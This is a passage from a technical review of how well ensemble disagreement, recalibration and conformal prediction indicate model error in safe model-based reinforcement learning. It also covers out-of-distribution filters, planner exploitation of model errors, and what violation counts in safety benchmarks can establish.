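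Some of the gap between 0.22 and Singh's 0.90 comes from how the correlations were calculated. Singh pools all steps of a rollout, and since spread and error both tend to grow with time, even an uninformative estimate that grew steadily would correlate well with error. Khan and Šiljak compare rollouts at the same step. When they pooled the steps, a plain step counter ranked errors as well as the ensemble did. In Singh's data, the spread beat the counter, and its correlation with error at a single step was 0.83, so pooling can't explain the whole gap.

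The ranking also depends on how the actions are chosen. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.678 for a five-member ensemble on data similar to what a task policy produces, but 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on data from random actions.

A change in the environment can even make ensemble disagreement fall as error rises. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery mid-rollout, physical error rose by a factor of 2.79 while disagreement fell to 0.77 of its normal value. An alarm that went off in 5% of ordinary rollouts went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor rollouts.

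### When members disagree more

An agent can at least treat high spread as a warning. However, Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that ensembles of image classifiers become less calibrated the more their members disagree, even on familiar data. If ensembles of dynamics models behave the same way, safety margins based on spread are least reliable when they are largest.

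Kirsch and Gal responded to a proposal to estimate a classifier's test error from disagreement among ensemble members, without labels. The estimate is accurate if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, but checking this calibration requires labels. A reinforcement learning agent has the same problem, because its labels are real transitions under the new policy, and it needs the estimate before it risks collecting them.

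Epistemic uncertainty should also fall as data accumulate. Fellaji and colleagues, who had found that it shrinks with network size, found that it mostly did fall with more data, with some blatant exceptions. Two common calibration techniques, label smoothing and a penalty on confident outputs, fixed neither problem. A new regularisation term, which pushes an ensemble towards maximal epistemic uncertainty in the absence of data, restored both expected trends without hurting accuracy. These results are for classifiers. In a filter such as UPSi, a spread that rises with more data could remove states from the trusted region, which UPSi's theory assumes can only grow.

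### Average coverage and the policy's path

Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain the true outcome at 9,500 of 10,000 test inputs. The model passes its calibration test, but if a policy spends all its time at the other 500 inputs, coverage along its path is zero. Policy search can lead to those inputs by exploiting the model's errors.

How bad this can get depends on how far the policy's inputs differ from the test inputs. Let $\alpha$ be the miss rate on the test distribution, and suppose the policy visits no input more than $w$ times as often as that distribution does. Then

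$$\text{miss rate on the policy's path} \le w\,\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is already uninformative at $w = 20$. The ratios multiply over a trajectory, so if a new policy makes each action at most 1.1 times as likely as the old policy did, a 50-step trajectory can be up to $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ times as likely.

Pointwise coverage doesn't carry over to sums such as cumulative cost either. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained five networks to predict the airflow over car bodies and computed the uncertainty of total drag in two ways. One method treated the errors at different surface points as independent, and the other computed the drag separately for each ensemble member. The two standard deviations differed by a factor of 15 to 22.

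### Rescaling

The simplest correction multiplies every spread by the same factor, the z-RMS computed on held-out data. This makes the z-RMS on those data exactly 1.

Tangsali and colleagues did this for each output of their ensemble, using 100 held-out fastback cars, the only body style in the training data. The multipliers were between 2.6 and 3.4. They then tested the 95% intervals on new cars:

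| Body style | Coverage before | Coverage after | z-RMS before | z-RMS after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastback | 68.1% | 95.4% | 3.05 | 0.99 |
| Notchback | 66.2% | 94.7% | 3.22 | 1.05 |
| Estateback | 66.6% | 94.7% | 3.24 | 1.06 |

Even five exact posterior draws would have reached only about 85% before rescaling, so the small ensemble explains part of the initial shortfall. The correction held up on two unseen body styles, which is encouraging, but on estatebacks the pressure error grew by 35% and the spread by only 11%. A fixed multiplier can't correct this mismatch because it scales the spread by the same factor for every body style. On a second dataset, of airfoils, Tangsali and colleagues tested a Gaussian process method and Monte Carlo dropout but no ensemble. At wing angles outside the training range, the z-RMS after rescaling rose to 4.7 for the Gaussian process method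 and 2.0 for Monte Carlo dropout.

Rescaling also leaves the shape of the error distribution unchanged. In the three-input example, a multiplier of 5.8 raises the third input's deviation to only 58 centimetres, when its error is 100, and makes the deviations for the other two almost six times too large. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation was close to 68%, but at two standard deviations it was 84% after 100 steps instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian. For models tested on episodes they had not seen, the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 checks, although the average coverage across all the checks was about right.

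### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces the single factor by a curve, so it can also correct the shape. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a method that Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon published in 2018 to the usual learning loop:

1. Run the agent, add the new transitions to the data, and set some aside for calibration.
2. Train the dynamics model on the rest.
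3. For each calibration transition, find the probability $p$ that the model gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred.
4. For each level $p$, count how often the outcome fell at or below the model's $p$-quantile, and fit an increasing curve $R(p)$ to these frequencies.
5. Plan with the corrected probabilities $R(p)$, then return to step 1.

For example, suppose 75% of outcomes fall below the model's 90% quantile and 90% fall below its 98% quantile. Then $R(0.90) = 0.75$ and $R(0.98) = 0.90$, so a planner that needs a true 90% quantile uses the model's 98% quantile.

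With enough data, the corrected probabilities match the observed frequencies, provided that the calibration data and future data are independent draws from the same distribution. The match holds only on average because the same correction curve is applied to every input. If the intervals are too wide in half the states and too narrow in the other half, the correction may leave them all unchanged.

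Malik and colleagues applied recalibration to PETS and reached near-optimal reward on HalfCheetah after about 180,000 steps, half as many as PETS needed without it. They also used a network with dropout to plan a supermarket chain's orders for its 100 best-selling items. Recalibration cut the total number of wasted and missing items from 20,506 to 16,793, or 18% (they write 14%).

However, waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2% of the items shipped, while shortages fell from 5.4% to 2.8%. The reward improved because it weighted the two equally, but if waste had been limited to 2%, the recalibrated planner would have broken a constraint that the original planner met. Better probabilities help a planner pursue its objective, but a quantity outside that objective can rise or fall.

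Their theorem states that a policy has the same value under any calibrated model as under the true dynamics. This value is averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run, and the model must be calibrated on those states. A model that ignores the current state and always predicts the long-run frequencies meets this condition. If a robot spends 10% of its time in danger, such a model predicts a 10% chance of danger both beside a cliff and a mile away. The model gives the correct average cost, but it can't be used to choose a direction that avoids the cliff.

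An ensemble also needs recalibrating as a whole. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show that averaging calibrated classifiers gives an underconfident prediction. Combining calibrated variances has the same effect. In the wall example, suppose each member's variance of 0.04 equals its mean squared error. The members' average squared error exceeds that of their mean prediction by the epistemic variance of 0.02, so the mean prediction has a mean squared error of 0.02. The ensemble's total variance is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, three times that error.

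### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a finite sample and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. The designer gives each of $n$ held-out cases a score, such as the error divided by the spread, and sorts the scores. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the multiplier is the $k$-th smallest score, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Suppose there are 19 held-out cases and the three largest scores are 2.4, 3.1 and 7.5. For $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 18 and the multiplier is 3.1. In the wall example, the mean prediction is 1.0 metres and the spread is 0.14, so the interval extends 0.44 metres either way. Its lower end of 0.56 is above the unsafe distance of 0.5, so the move passes. For $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 19, the multiplier is 7.5 and the move fails. For $\alpha = 0.01$, $k$ is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the interval is infinite. A finite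 interval at a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 cases.

The same argument gave the true cost a one-in-six chance of exceeding all five ensemble predictions. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. A bad spread makes the intervals wide or uneven, but they remain valid however poor the ensemble is, unless the spread is zero where the error is not.

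The 90% is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. With 19 calibration cases, there is about an 8% chance of drawing a set whose intervals cover less than 80% of future outcomes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) also controls this risk by reducing $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. Guaranteeing 90% coverage with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) this way requires at least 150 calibration cases.

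For a constraint on a whole episode, each calibration case should be an episode, because successive steps are not exchangeable. If the score is the largest error at any step, the resulting tube contains the entire path with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A plan whose tube avoids every unsafe state then satisfies the chance constraint, and risk does not accumulate as it would with separate intervals for each step. This guarantee is weaker than uniform coverage because it applies only to trajectories like those in the calibration set.

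### When the policy changes

A learning agent breaks exchangeability every time it updates its policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a car that calibrates its predictions of pedestrians while driving slowly. When the car speeds up, the pedestrians react differently, and the prediction tube calibrated at low speed is no longer guaranteed to contain them.

A second problem arises when the agent uses the intervals to choose its policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier conformal methods can cover the outcomes of any fixed policy, even a new one, but that a policy chosen using the intervals depends on the calibration data, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

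One response is to adjust the intervals during operation. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, combine such a rule with an approximate Gaussian process. The score is the error in a predicted safety margin, and the agent takes only actions whose predicted margin exceeds the current quantile of past scores. After each step, the rule updates the level $a_k$ that sets this quantile:

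$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \eta(\alpha - \text{miss}_k),$$

where $\text{miss}_k$ is 1 if the error exceeded the quantile and 0 otherwise. Adding up the updates shows that the miss rate over $K$ steps is $\alpha + (a_1 - a_{K+1})/(\eta K)$. This approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of data, as long as $a_k$ stays bounded.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so Zhou and colleagues' theorem, which gives a probability for each step, still needs exchangeability. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, twenty easy steps without a miss raise $a_k$ from 0.1 to 0.2, so the robot's margin is narrowest just as it reaches the first difficult stretch. Like the adjustment of $\kappa$ in CAP, the rule becomes more cautious only after a miss.

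Another response is to widen the interval in advance, by enough to offset the largest effect the change could have on coverage. *When Environments Shift* (2026) takes this approach to planning among other road users, whose behaviour may differ from the calibration data because of traffic density or visibility. The designer has to supply a bound on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. If that distance is at most 0.03, for example, a 98% tube still has at least 95% coverage.

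Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive the allowance from the policy update. They assume that the system is Lipschitz continuous, so changing every control input by at most $\Delta$ moves the trajectory by at most $\beta_T\Delta$. After each batch of episodes, the agent computes a new conformal radius and adds $\beta_T\Delta$ to it before adopting the next plan. With a conformal radius of 0.8 metres, $\beta_T = 4$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the next tube has a radius of $0.8 + 4 \times 0.1 = 1.2$ metres. The method needs a safe first plan. Its guarantee held in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter.

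The constant $\beta_T$ can be large. If the dynamics multiply deviations by 1.1 at each step and each unit of control moves the state by one unit, the earlier formula for compounding error gives $\beta_{25} \approx 98$. The same change of 0.1 would then add almost 10 metres to the radius.

Prinster and colleagues limit the policy instead of widening the interval. Their method uses data on how often a safe policy violates the constraint, and caps the ratio of the new policy's probability for any action to the safe policy's. It begins with a tight cap and loosens it while a reweighted, slightly inflated risk estimate stays within the user's tolerance. The agent then samples actions from the new policy and randomly rejects some to respect the cap. The guarantee holds for a finite sample, accounts for the selection of the cap and requires no dynamics model, so errors in an ensemble's spread can't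 invalidate it.

The method has been tested on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. In its basic setting, the policy's actions do not affect which situations it meets next. A robot's actions do, so applying the method to a robot would mean treating a whole trajectory as one action. If the safe policy violates the constraint in 1% of episodes and the tolerance is 5%, the simple bound $w\alpha$ allows trajectories to become at most five times as likely as under the safe policy. Spread evenly over 50 steps, that is a ratio of only about 1.03 per action.

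## Why members can agree and be wrong outside the training data

Rescaling, recalibration and conformal prediction all correct an ensemble's spread using data that resemble the cases where it will be used. When an agent reaches states unlike those data, disagreement among the members may be its only warning before it acts. Disagreement can stay low in such states for several unrelated reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

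### Networks that extrapolate alike

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes one linear function plus a constant in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that an input moving away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From that point the prediction continues in a straight line, whatever the real function does. The paper also proves that a classifier's confidence then approaches 100% in almost every direction.

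The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. But *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that predictions become linear a short distance outside the training data.

Suppose an ensemble learns how far a car travels while braking from 10 m/s. Its only input is the road's friction coefficient $\mu$, and the true distance is about $5.1/\mu$ metres. All the training data come from dry roads with $\mu$ between 0.7 and 0.9. At $\mu = 0.7$, five members correctly predict 7.3 metres. Below 0.7, each member extends the last linear piece of its fit, so their predictions rise by 9, 9.25, 9.5, 9.75 and 10 metres per unit decrease in $\mu$.

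| Surface | Average prediction | True distance | Spread | Error divided by spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet road, $\mu = 0.4$ | 10.1 m | 12.7 m | 0.11 m | 25 |
| Snow, $\mu = 0.2$ | 12.0 m | 25.5 m | 0.18 m | 76 |
| Ice, $\mu = 0.1$ | 13.0 m | 51.0 m | 0.21 m | 179 |

The members' predictions for ice agree to within 60 centimetres, but the car needs 38 metres more than predicted. The spread grows with distance from the data, but only in proportion to the small differences in slope between the five lines, while the true curve bends away from all of them. A multiplier fitted on wet roads would be about seven times too small on ice. A Gaussian process with a length-scale of 0.2 would have returned almost to its prior uncertainty at that distance from the data.

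Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured this effect on a target that falls with the square of the distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, the ensemble's disagreement was only 0.09 times its error. They attribute this to the members all extrapolating linearly in the same direction. On a second target, $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, the ratio was about 0.23. That function stays between −1 and 1, but the average error was above 4, so many predictions fell outside that range. Checking the predictions against the range would have caught errors that the disagreement understated.

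Smoother activation functions don't solve the problem. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, to predict $x^2$ from data between −3 and 3. At $x = 200$, one network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Building in known structure helped only where the structure applied. An ensemble that computed the distance from the origin exactly stayed accurate at unseen angles, but its error at unseen distances was twice that of the ordinary ensemble.

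With images and other high-dimensional inputs, networks' predictions often drift instead towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*). This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, such as the average training value. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constant terms dominate the output. The pattern held across eight datasets, with exceptions such as adversarial inputs.

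Members that all predict the same average will agree, although Kang and colleagues did not measure disagreement. In their experiments with Gaussian outputs, the predicted variance rose as inputs became less familiar. A penalty based on predicted noise, like CAP's, could therefore rise on an unfamiliar image even when the spread between members does not. Relying on this would be unwise, because Chua and colleagues saw the predicted variance of Gaussian outputs collapse away from the training data.

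### Wider networks, smaller spread

Fellaji and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty shrank as their classifiers grew. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reproduced the effect and proposed an explanation. The variance between averages of $M$ independent networks is $1/M$ of the variance between single networks. In a toy problem with four noisy points from a sine curve, Kirsch compared ten averages of up to 64 networks each. Their disagreement shrank steadily as more networks went into each average, although the data stayed the same.

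Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages many internal parts, much as an ensemble averages its members. If one wide network behaved like the average of 16 narrow ones, the spread of an ensemble of wide networks would be a quarter as large. A penalty weight tuned on the narrow networks would then have to be four times larger, unless the model's error also fell.

The evidence is consistent with this hypothesis but does not establish it. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied their width. Wider networks disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy barely changed. Disagreement still separated the clothing from the digits, and did so slightly better in the wider networks. Fellaji and colleagues, using small photographs instead of digits, had found that this separation got much worse as width increased. If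 the designer resets a filter's threshold for each network, the filter might therefore still work after a change of width that would make a fixed penalty weight unusable, but this depends on the data.

Kirsch also writes that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, which would eliminate disagreement among ensemble members. That conflicts with the formula of He and colleagues for very wide networks, in which every member keeps part of its own random starting function. Increasing width can reduce their disagreement without necessarily eliminating it.

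A partial remedy is to extract several smaller networks from a large one. Kirsch took a wide digit classifier and learned ten masks, each selecting part of its weights, so that the resulting networks classified well but differed as much as possible. They disagreed about as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This method requires less training, but the disagreement among those wide networks had already shrunk.

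### Changes the input does not show

Once training ends, the spread of the members' predictions is a fixed function of the state and action. Worn tyres or a heavy load can change how a robot moves, but if the state contains only position and speed, the model receives the same inputs as before and returns the same spread. A Gaussian process has the same limitation, and its coverage theorem assumes that the true function never changes.

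Khan and Šiljak saw an even worse case, in which disagreement fell when they made the floor slippery.

Members may keep agreeing on a wrong prediction for some time after new data arrives. Suppose the agent has braked 900 times at a certain speed with good tyres, losing 1 m/s each time, and 100 times with worn tyres, losing 0.5 m/s. A member that fits all the data by least squares predicts a loss of 0.95 m/s, which is 0.45 m/s too high for worn tyres. If the members use bootstrap samples, their spread is about 0.005 m/s, or one ninetieth of that error. If they all train on the same data, the spread can be zero. The members' noise outputs would rise to about 0.15 m/s, so the change in tyres would appear as randomness in the environment. Discarding old data would correct the prediction faster, but it would also remove information that is still accurate.

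A better defence is to compare predictions with outcomes. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) considers one replanning rule based on ensemble disagreement, which the robot can compute from the stored plan alone, and another that compares the predicted result of a push with the observed one. In the braking example, if speed changes normally have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the speed change from the first braking on worn tyres is five standard deviations from the prediction. The robot has to brake once to find this out, so the check helps only if that first attempt is survivable.

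### Unfamiliar images

A robot that uses cameras usually plans in a latent space, a compressed internal description of each image. An encoder produces the description, and a dynamics model predicts how it changes. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar scene to a familiar description, no model that relies on that description can detect that the scene is unfamiliar. Replacing the ensemble with a Gaussian process would not help because, as Tangsali and colleagues point out, it would measure distances between learned features.

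Ensemble members can also agree on predicted futures that are wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained an image model on a simulated car whose data never showed it entering a forbidden region. When they simulated actions that drove the car into the region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place outside. Khan and Šiljak describe similar findings for recurrent image models, where long rollouts drift back into well-known parts of the latent space. The members then agree more, even as the rollout becomes less accurate.

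Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, measures uncertainty about the transition instead of the predicted state, because the transition into the forbidden region is unfamiliar even if the predicted state looks ordinary.

1. After training the image model, they train an ensemble to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The disagreement score $u$ is a divergence between the members' Gaussian predictions.
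2. They set a threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories, so that familiar trajectories rarely exceed it.
3. They combine a learned failure classifier $\ell(z)$, which is negative in known failures, with the uncertainty into a single safety margin, $\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$. An uncertain transition thus counts as a failure.
4. Reinforcement learning inside the model finds a backup policy that keeps the lowest future margin as high as possible. The filter hands over to this policy if the proposed action leads to a state from which even the backup policy would fail.

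With $\ell = 0.6$, $\epsilon = 1$, $u = 1.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the margin is −0.3, so the filter treats the transition as a failure even though the classifier classifies the state as safe. The conformal step limits false alarms on familiar data but does not bound how many dangerous transitions stay below the threshold.

In a test on the simulated car, the training data were 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the forbidden region. Because the true dynamics were known, Seo and colleagues could check the filter's verdict against the correct answer:

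| Measure of unfamiliarity | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence between members (UNISafe) | 93% | 95% |
| Variance of the members' means | 88% | 97% |
| Largest predicted noise | 78% | 88% |
| Likelihood of latent state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Likelihood of latent state alone | 99% | 56% |

The detector in the last row used only the latent state and missed 44% of unsafe states, which shows how much the encoder can obscure. The second measure, which the paper calls "total uncertainty", is the variance of the members' means, or the square of their spread. Ordinary spread therefore did about as well here as the more elaborate divergence. The threshold mattered more than the choice of measure. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that UNISafe detected from 95% to 43%.

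In a harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time with no filter, 30% with a filter that knew only the labelled failures, and 20% with UNISafe. Using the variance of the means gave the lowest failure rate, 18%, but 28% of attempts ran out of time, compared with 8% for UNISafe. Disagreement clearly helps detect danger in these tasks, but a 20% failure rate is still far above what most safety constraints would allow.

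Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble is separate from the image model and may not reflect that model's real uncertainty. They also assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur during operation.

### Hazards missing from the learned cost

An agent that has never met a hazard lacks data on the hazard's cost as well as its dynamics. If a warehouse robot has never encountered a glass door, five dynamics models' predictions of where it will be after driving into one may differ by a metre. But if the cost network labels all five positions as safe, even the worst member's cost is zero, and the plan satisfies the constraint. A penalty on the spread of the predicted positions would at least increase with the disagreement.

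The cost networks in an ensemble can all make the same error on unfamiliar scenes, though randomised priors make that less likely. The problem is worse when the networks revert to the average cost in the training data. If one training step in 1,000 was unsafe, a network that does this predicts a cost of 0.001 for every unfamiliar scene, so a hundred steps through such scenes have a predicted cost of only 0.1.

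UNISafe avoids the problem by treating unfamiliar transitions as failures whether or not anyone has labelled them. In the car experiment, the classifier had no examples of failure, so the filter had to find the unsafe region from uncertainty alone. In the block task, however, a filter trained only on successful attempts still let the arm fail 28% of the time, even though every failure was outside its training data.

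The alternative is to supply the missing examples. *SAFER* (2026), a planning method for automated driving, uses failures that its designers stage offline and an expert annotates. It then refits the model on the states that the planner reaches. This gives the cost model examples of crashes without crashing on the road, but it covers only the hazards that the designers thought to stage.

### Model exploitation

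A planner tends to find plans whose cost the ensemble underestimates, because it cannot distinguish an underestimated cost from a low one. Subtracting a penalty for spread among the members' predictions steers the search away from errors with high spread, but leaves plans for which the error is large and the members agree.

Suppose a robot can choose among 100 safe routes and 1,000 faster but unsafe ones, and the ensemble's spread exposes 99% of the unsafe routes. The ten it misses make up only 9% of the 110 routes that pass, but they are faster than every safe route, so the planner still picks an unsafe route. One undetected unsafe plan is enough to cause this if it scores better than every safe plan, and a longer search is more likely to find one.

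*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large policy sets unless the model ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. Even for a small, fixed list of policies, there is no general guarantee against exploitability.

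The result also applies to cost, since cost is a reward with its sign reversed. However, it doesn't establish how large the reversals are, and small ones may be harmless. A model that reverses the order of two costs, 8.01 and 8.02, is exploitable by this definition but harmless if the limit is 10. The paper therefore also defines a version of exploitability that tolerates small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which larger ones cannot occur.

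Measurements suggest that how much a planner exploits model errors depends heavily on how it searches. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link arm swings itself upright, which it attributes to the short horizon and replanning at every step. *Back on Track* (2026) samples plans close to what the existing policy would do, which reduces exploitation without eliminating it. *Second Thoughts* (2026) uses a plan only after comparing it with the action that the policy would otherwise take. Average success on precise manipulation tasks was 53% with this check and 32% without it. All three papers measured task performance, which suffers little if the planner occasionally exploits a model error, but a safety constraint may not allow even occasional exploitation.

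Plans can be overoptimistic even when the dynamics model is accurate. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, and offline training still failed. Short rollouts from a fixed dataset reach some states only at their final step. The critic never corrects its value estimates for those states, but it uses them to update its estimates for earlier states. Ensemble members could therefore agree because they are all exactly right about the dynamics, and the agent's value estimates would still be wrong.

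### How ensembles fare when the data shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence in favour of ensembles. It compared the uncertainty estimates of several kinds of classifier on images, text and online advertising data. Two of the image datasets were distorted in 16 ways, such as by blurring, at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy under shift and the best calibration under the stronger shifts, and five members gave most of the benefit. Adjusting confidence on held-out data worked well on undistorted images but failed on distorted ones.

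This is good evidence that ensembles are a sensible default, although a variational method was more robust on rotated and shifted digits. The tests also changed only the inputs, so a blurred picture of a dog still showed a dog, whereas worn tyres change the right answer itself. Ovadia and colleagues judged the ensemble's overall probabilities, which can be good even if disagreement between the members contributes little, as Abe and colleagues later argued.

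Later work suggests that ranking holds up better than scale under a distribution shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested whether agreement between models predicts their accuracy on shifted images. On one dataset, the rank correlation was 0.979 even though calibration was much worse than on ordinary data. The correlation was lower on a second dataset with better calibration. For a safety method, this favours thresholds over penalties, although a ranking that is good on average can still misplace the most dangerous inputs.

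Tangsali and colleagues found something similar for regression. They used their airflow ensemble's average spread to separate unfamiliar car bodies from the fastbacks in the training data. A randomly chosen estateback had a higher spread than a randomly chosen fastback 88% of the time. For notchbacks the figure was 56%, barely above chance, but the pressure error was only 4% higher for notchbacks than for fastbacks, so failing to flag them did little harm. The Gaussian process's epistemic uncertainty was worse at separating both from fastbacks, at 68% for estatebacks and 45% for notchbacks.

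In control, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says, citing a 2022 study, that error outside the data is typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. Lu and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8, which broadly support this, as do Seo and colleagues' car experiment and Eisele and colleagues' cart-pole measurements. In all of these cases, the model's inputs were visibly different from the training data, and the dynamics were the same ones that had produced that data. Ensemble spread seems to indicate error reasonably well under those two conditions.

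### Training members to disagree

Ordinary training doesn't require members to differ away from the data, but a designer can add that requirement. Hein and colleagues added an equivalent one for a single classifier. Half the images in each training batch were noise, and the network had to assign every class the same probability on them. Training on these noise images still left confident predictions nearby, so they searched the neighbourhood of each one for the point of highest confidence and trained the network there too, much as a planner would search for a model's weak spots. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and also helped on unrelated image datasets not used in training, while test error stayed about the same.

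*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains for disagreement directly, in a satellite-image network with several output heads. It blurs each training image with probability 0.3 and trains the heads to label clean images correctly and to disagree as much as possible on blurred ones.

For a dynamics model, artificial states and actions far from the recorded ones would take the place of noise or blur. In the braking example, a designer could train the members to disagree below $\mu = 0.6$, and the ensemble would then raise an alarm on ice. The size of that disagreement would reflect the training objective rather than evidence about stopping distances, so a designer could use it to set a threshold but not a margin in metres. This method also would not detect worn tyres, because braking on them produces inputs that look like ordinary training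 data, where the same objective trains the members to agree.

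## What low violation counts in benchmarks can establish

Ensemble members can agree and still be wrong, so much of the case for these methods depends on how their agents behave in tests. A low violation count is direct evidence of how well an agent satisfies its constraints, but the ensemble may have contributed little to that result.

### The benchmarks and what they count

Researchers tested LAMBDA, CERL, ActSafe and SOOPER on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated navigation tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes its 18 constrained environments. In each, one of three robots has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random before every episode. Each step with an unsafe interaction receives a cost of 1, however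 serious the interaction is.

In Safety Gym, the designer sets the cost limit. The usual choice is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a policy can spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe situations and still stay within the limit.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average return, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate includes accidents during exploration, which a test of the final policy would miss. They acknowledge that a run whose costs vary widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

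*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots, speed limits and more realistic camera images. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) describes the Real-World RL suite, which limits physical quantities such as joint angles, joint speeds and the force on a robot's feet. The Real-World RL suite counts violations of each constraint separately throughout training and has a setting that makes the constraints stricter or looser.

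### Three verdicts on the same ten episodes

Suppose a policy takes 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 40 and 60 unsafe steps in ten episodes. The average is 20, which is within the limit of 25. But two of the ten episodes exceed the limit, so the policy would probably fail a chance constraint that allows this in only 5% of episodes. Every episode would also violate a ban on unsafe steps.

Ten episodes are too few even to show whether the expected cost is within the limit. The standard deviation of these costs is 17.3, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about $20 + 1.83 \times 17.3/\sqrt{10} \approx 30$. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that breaks it. This policy would therefore rank above one that averaged 26, although a second test could easily reverse the order.

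Rare accidents are harder to detect. If a robot gets stuck in a danger zone for 900 steps in 1% of episodes, this adds 9 to its expected cost. Ten test episodes would miss the problem 90% of the time, and the 128 simulated trajectories that Wendl and colleagues used for each estimate would miss it 28% of the time.

### How much a clean record proves

The earlier bound for a fixed policy tested on sampled models also works for episodes. If $n$ independent episodes are all clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability $p$ of a violation per episode follows from the same formula:

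$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In their race-car experiment, Vignola and colleagues ran 225 online episodes, 75 with each of three seeds. If no episode had exceeded the cost limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of exceeding it would be 1.3%. But they report the average cost over the three seeds, which can stay within the limit even if one run exceeds it. The calculation also assumes 225 independent trials of a single policy, but their policy changed as it learned.

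When the policy changes during training, the bound applies to the average violation rate over the record. Suppose the first 215 policies never violate the constraint and the last ten each violate it in 26% of episodes. The record would still show no violations 5% of the time, and the designer would then deploy one of the unsafe policies. To test the final policy, the designer has to stop training and run new episodes. As with sampled models, bounding the violation rate at 5% takes 59 episodes without a violation, a 1% bound takes 299, and a 0.1% bound takes 2,995.

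A designer who wants to know whether the method will work in the next training run has even less evidence, because each run counts as one trial. If three independent runs are all safe, the upper bound on the share of future runs that are unsafe is still 63% at the same confidence level. The bound falls to 45% after five safe runs and 11% after 25. The three race-car runs also shared a car and a starting dataset, so they provide little evidence about how results would vary with either.

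### Other reasons for low cost

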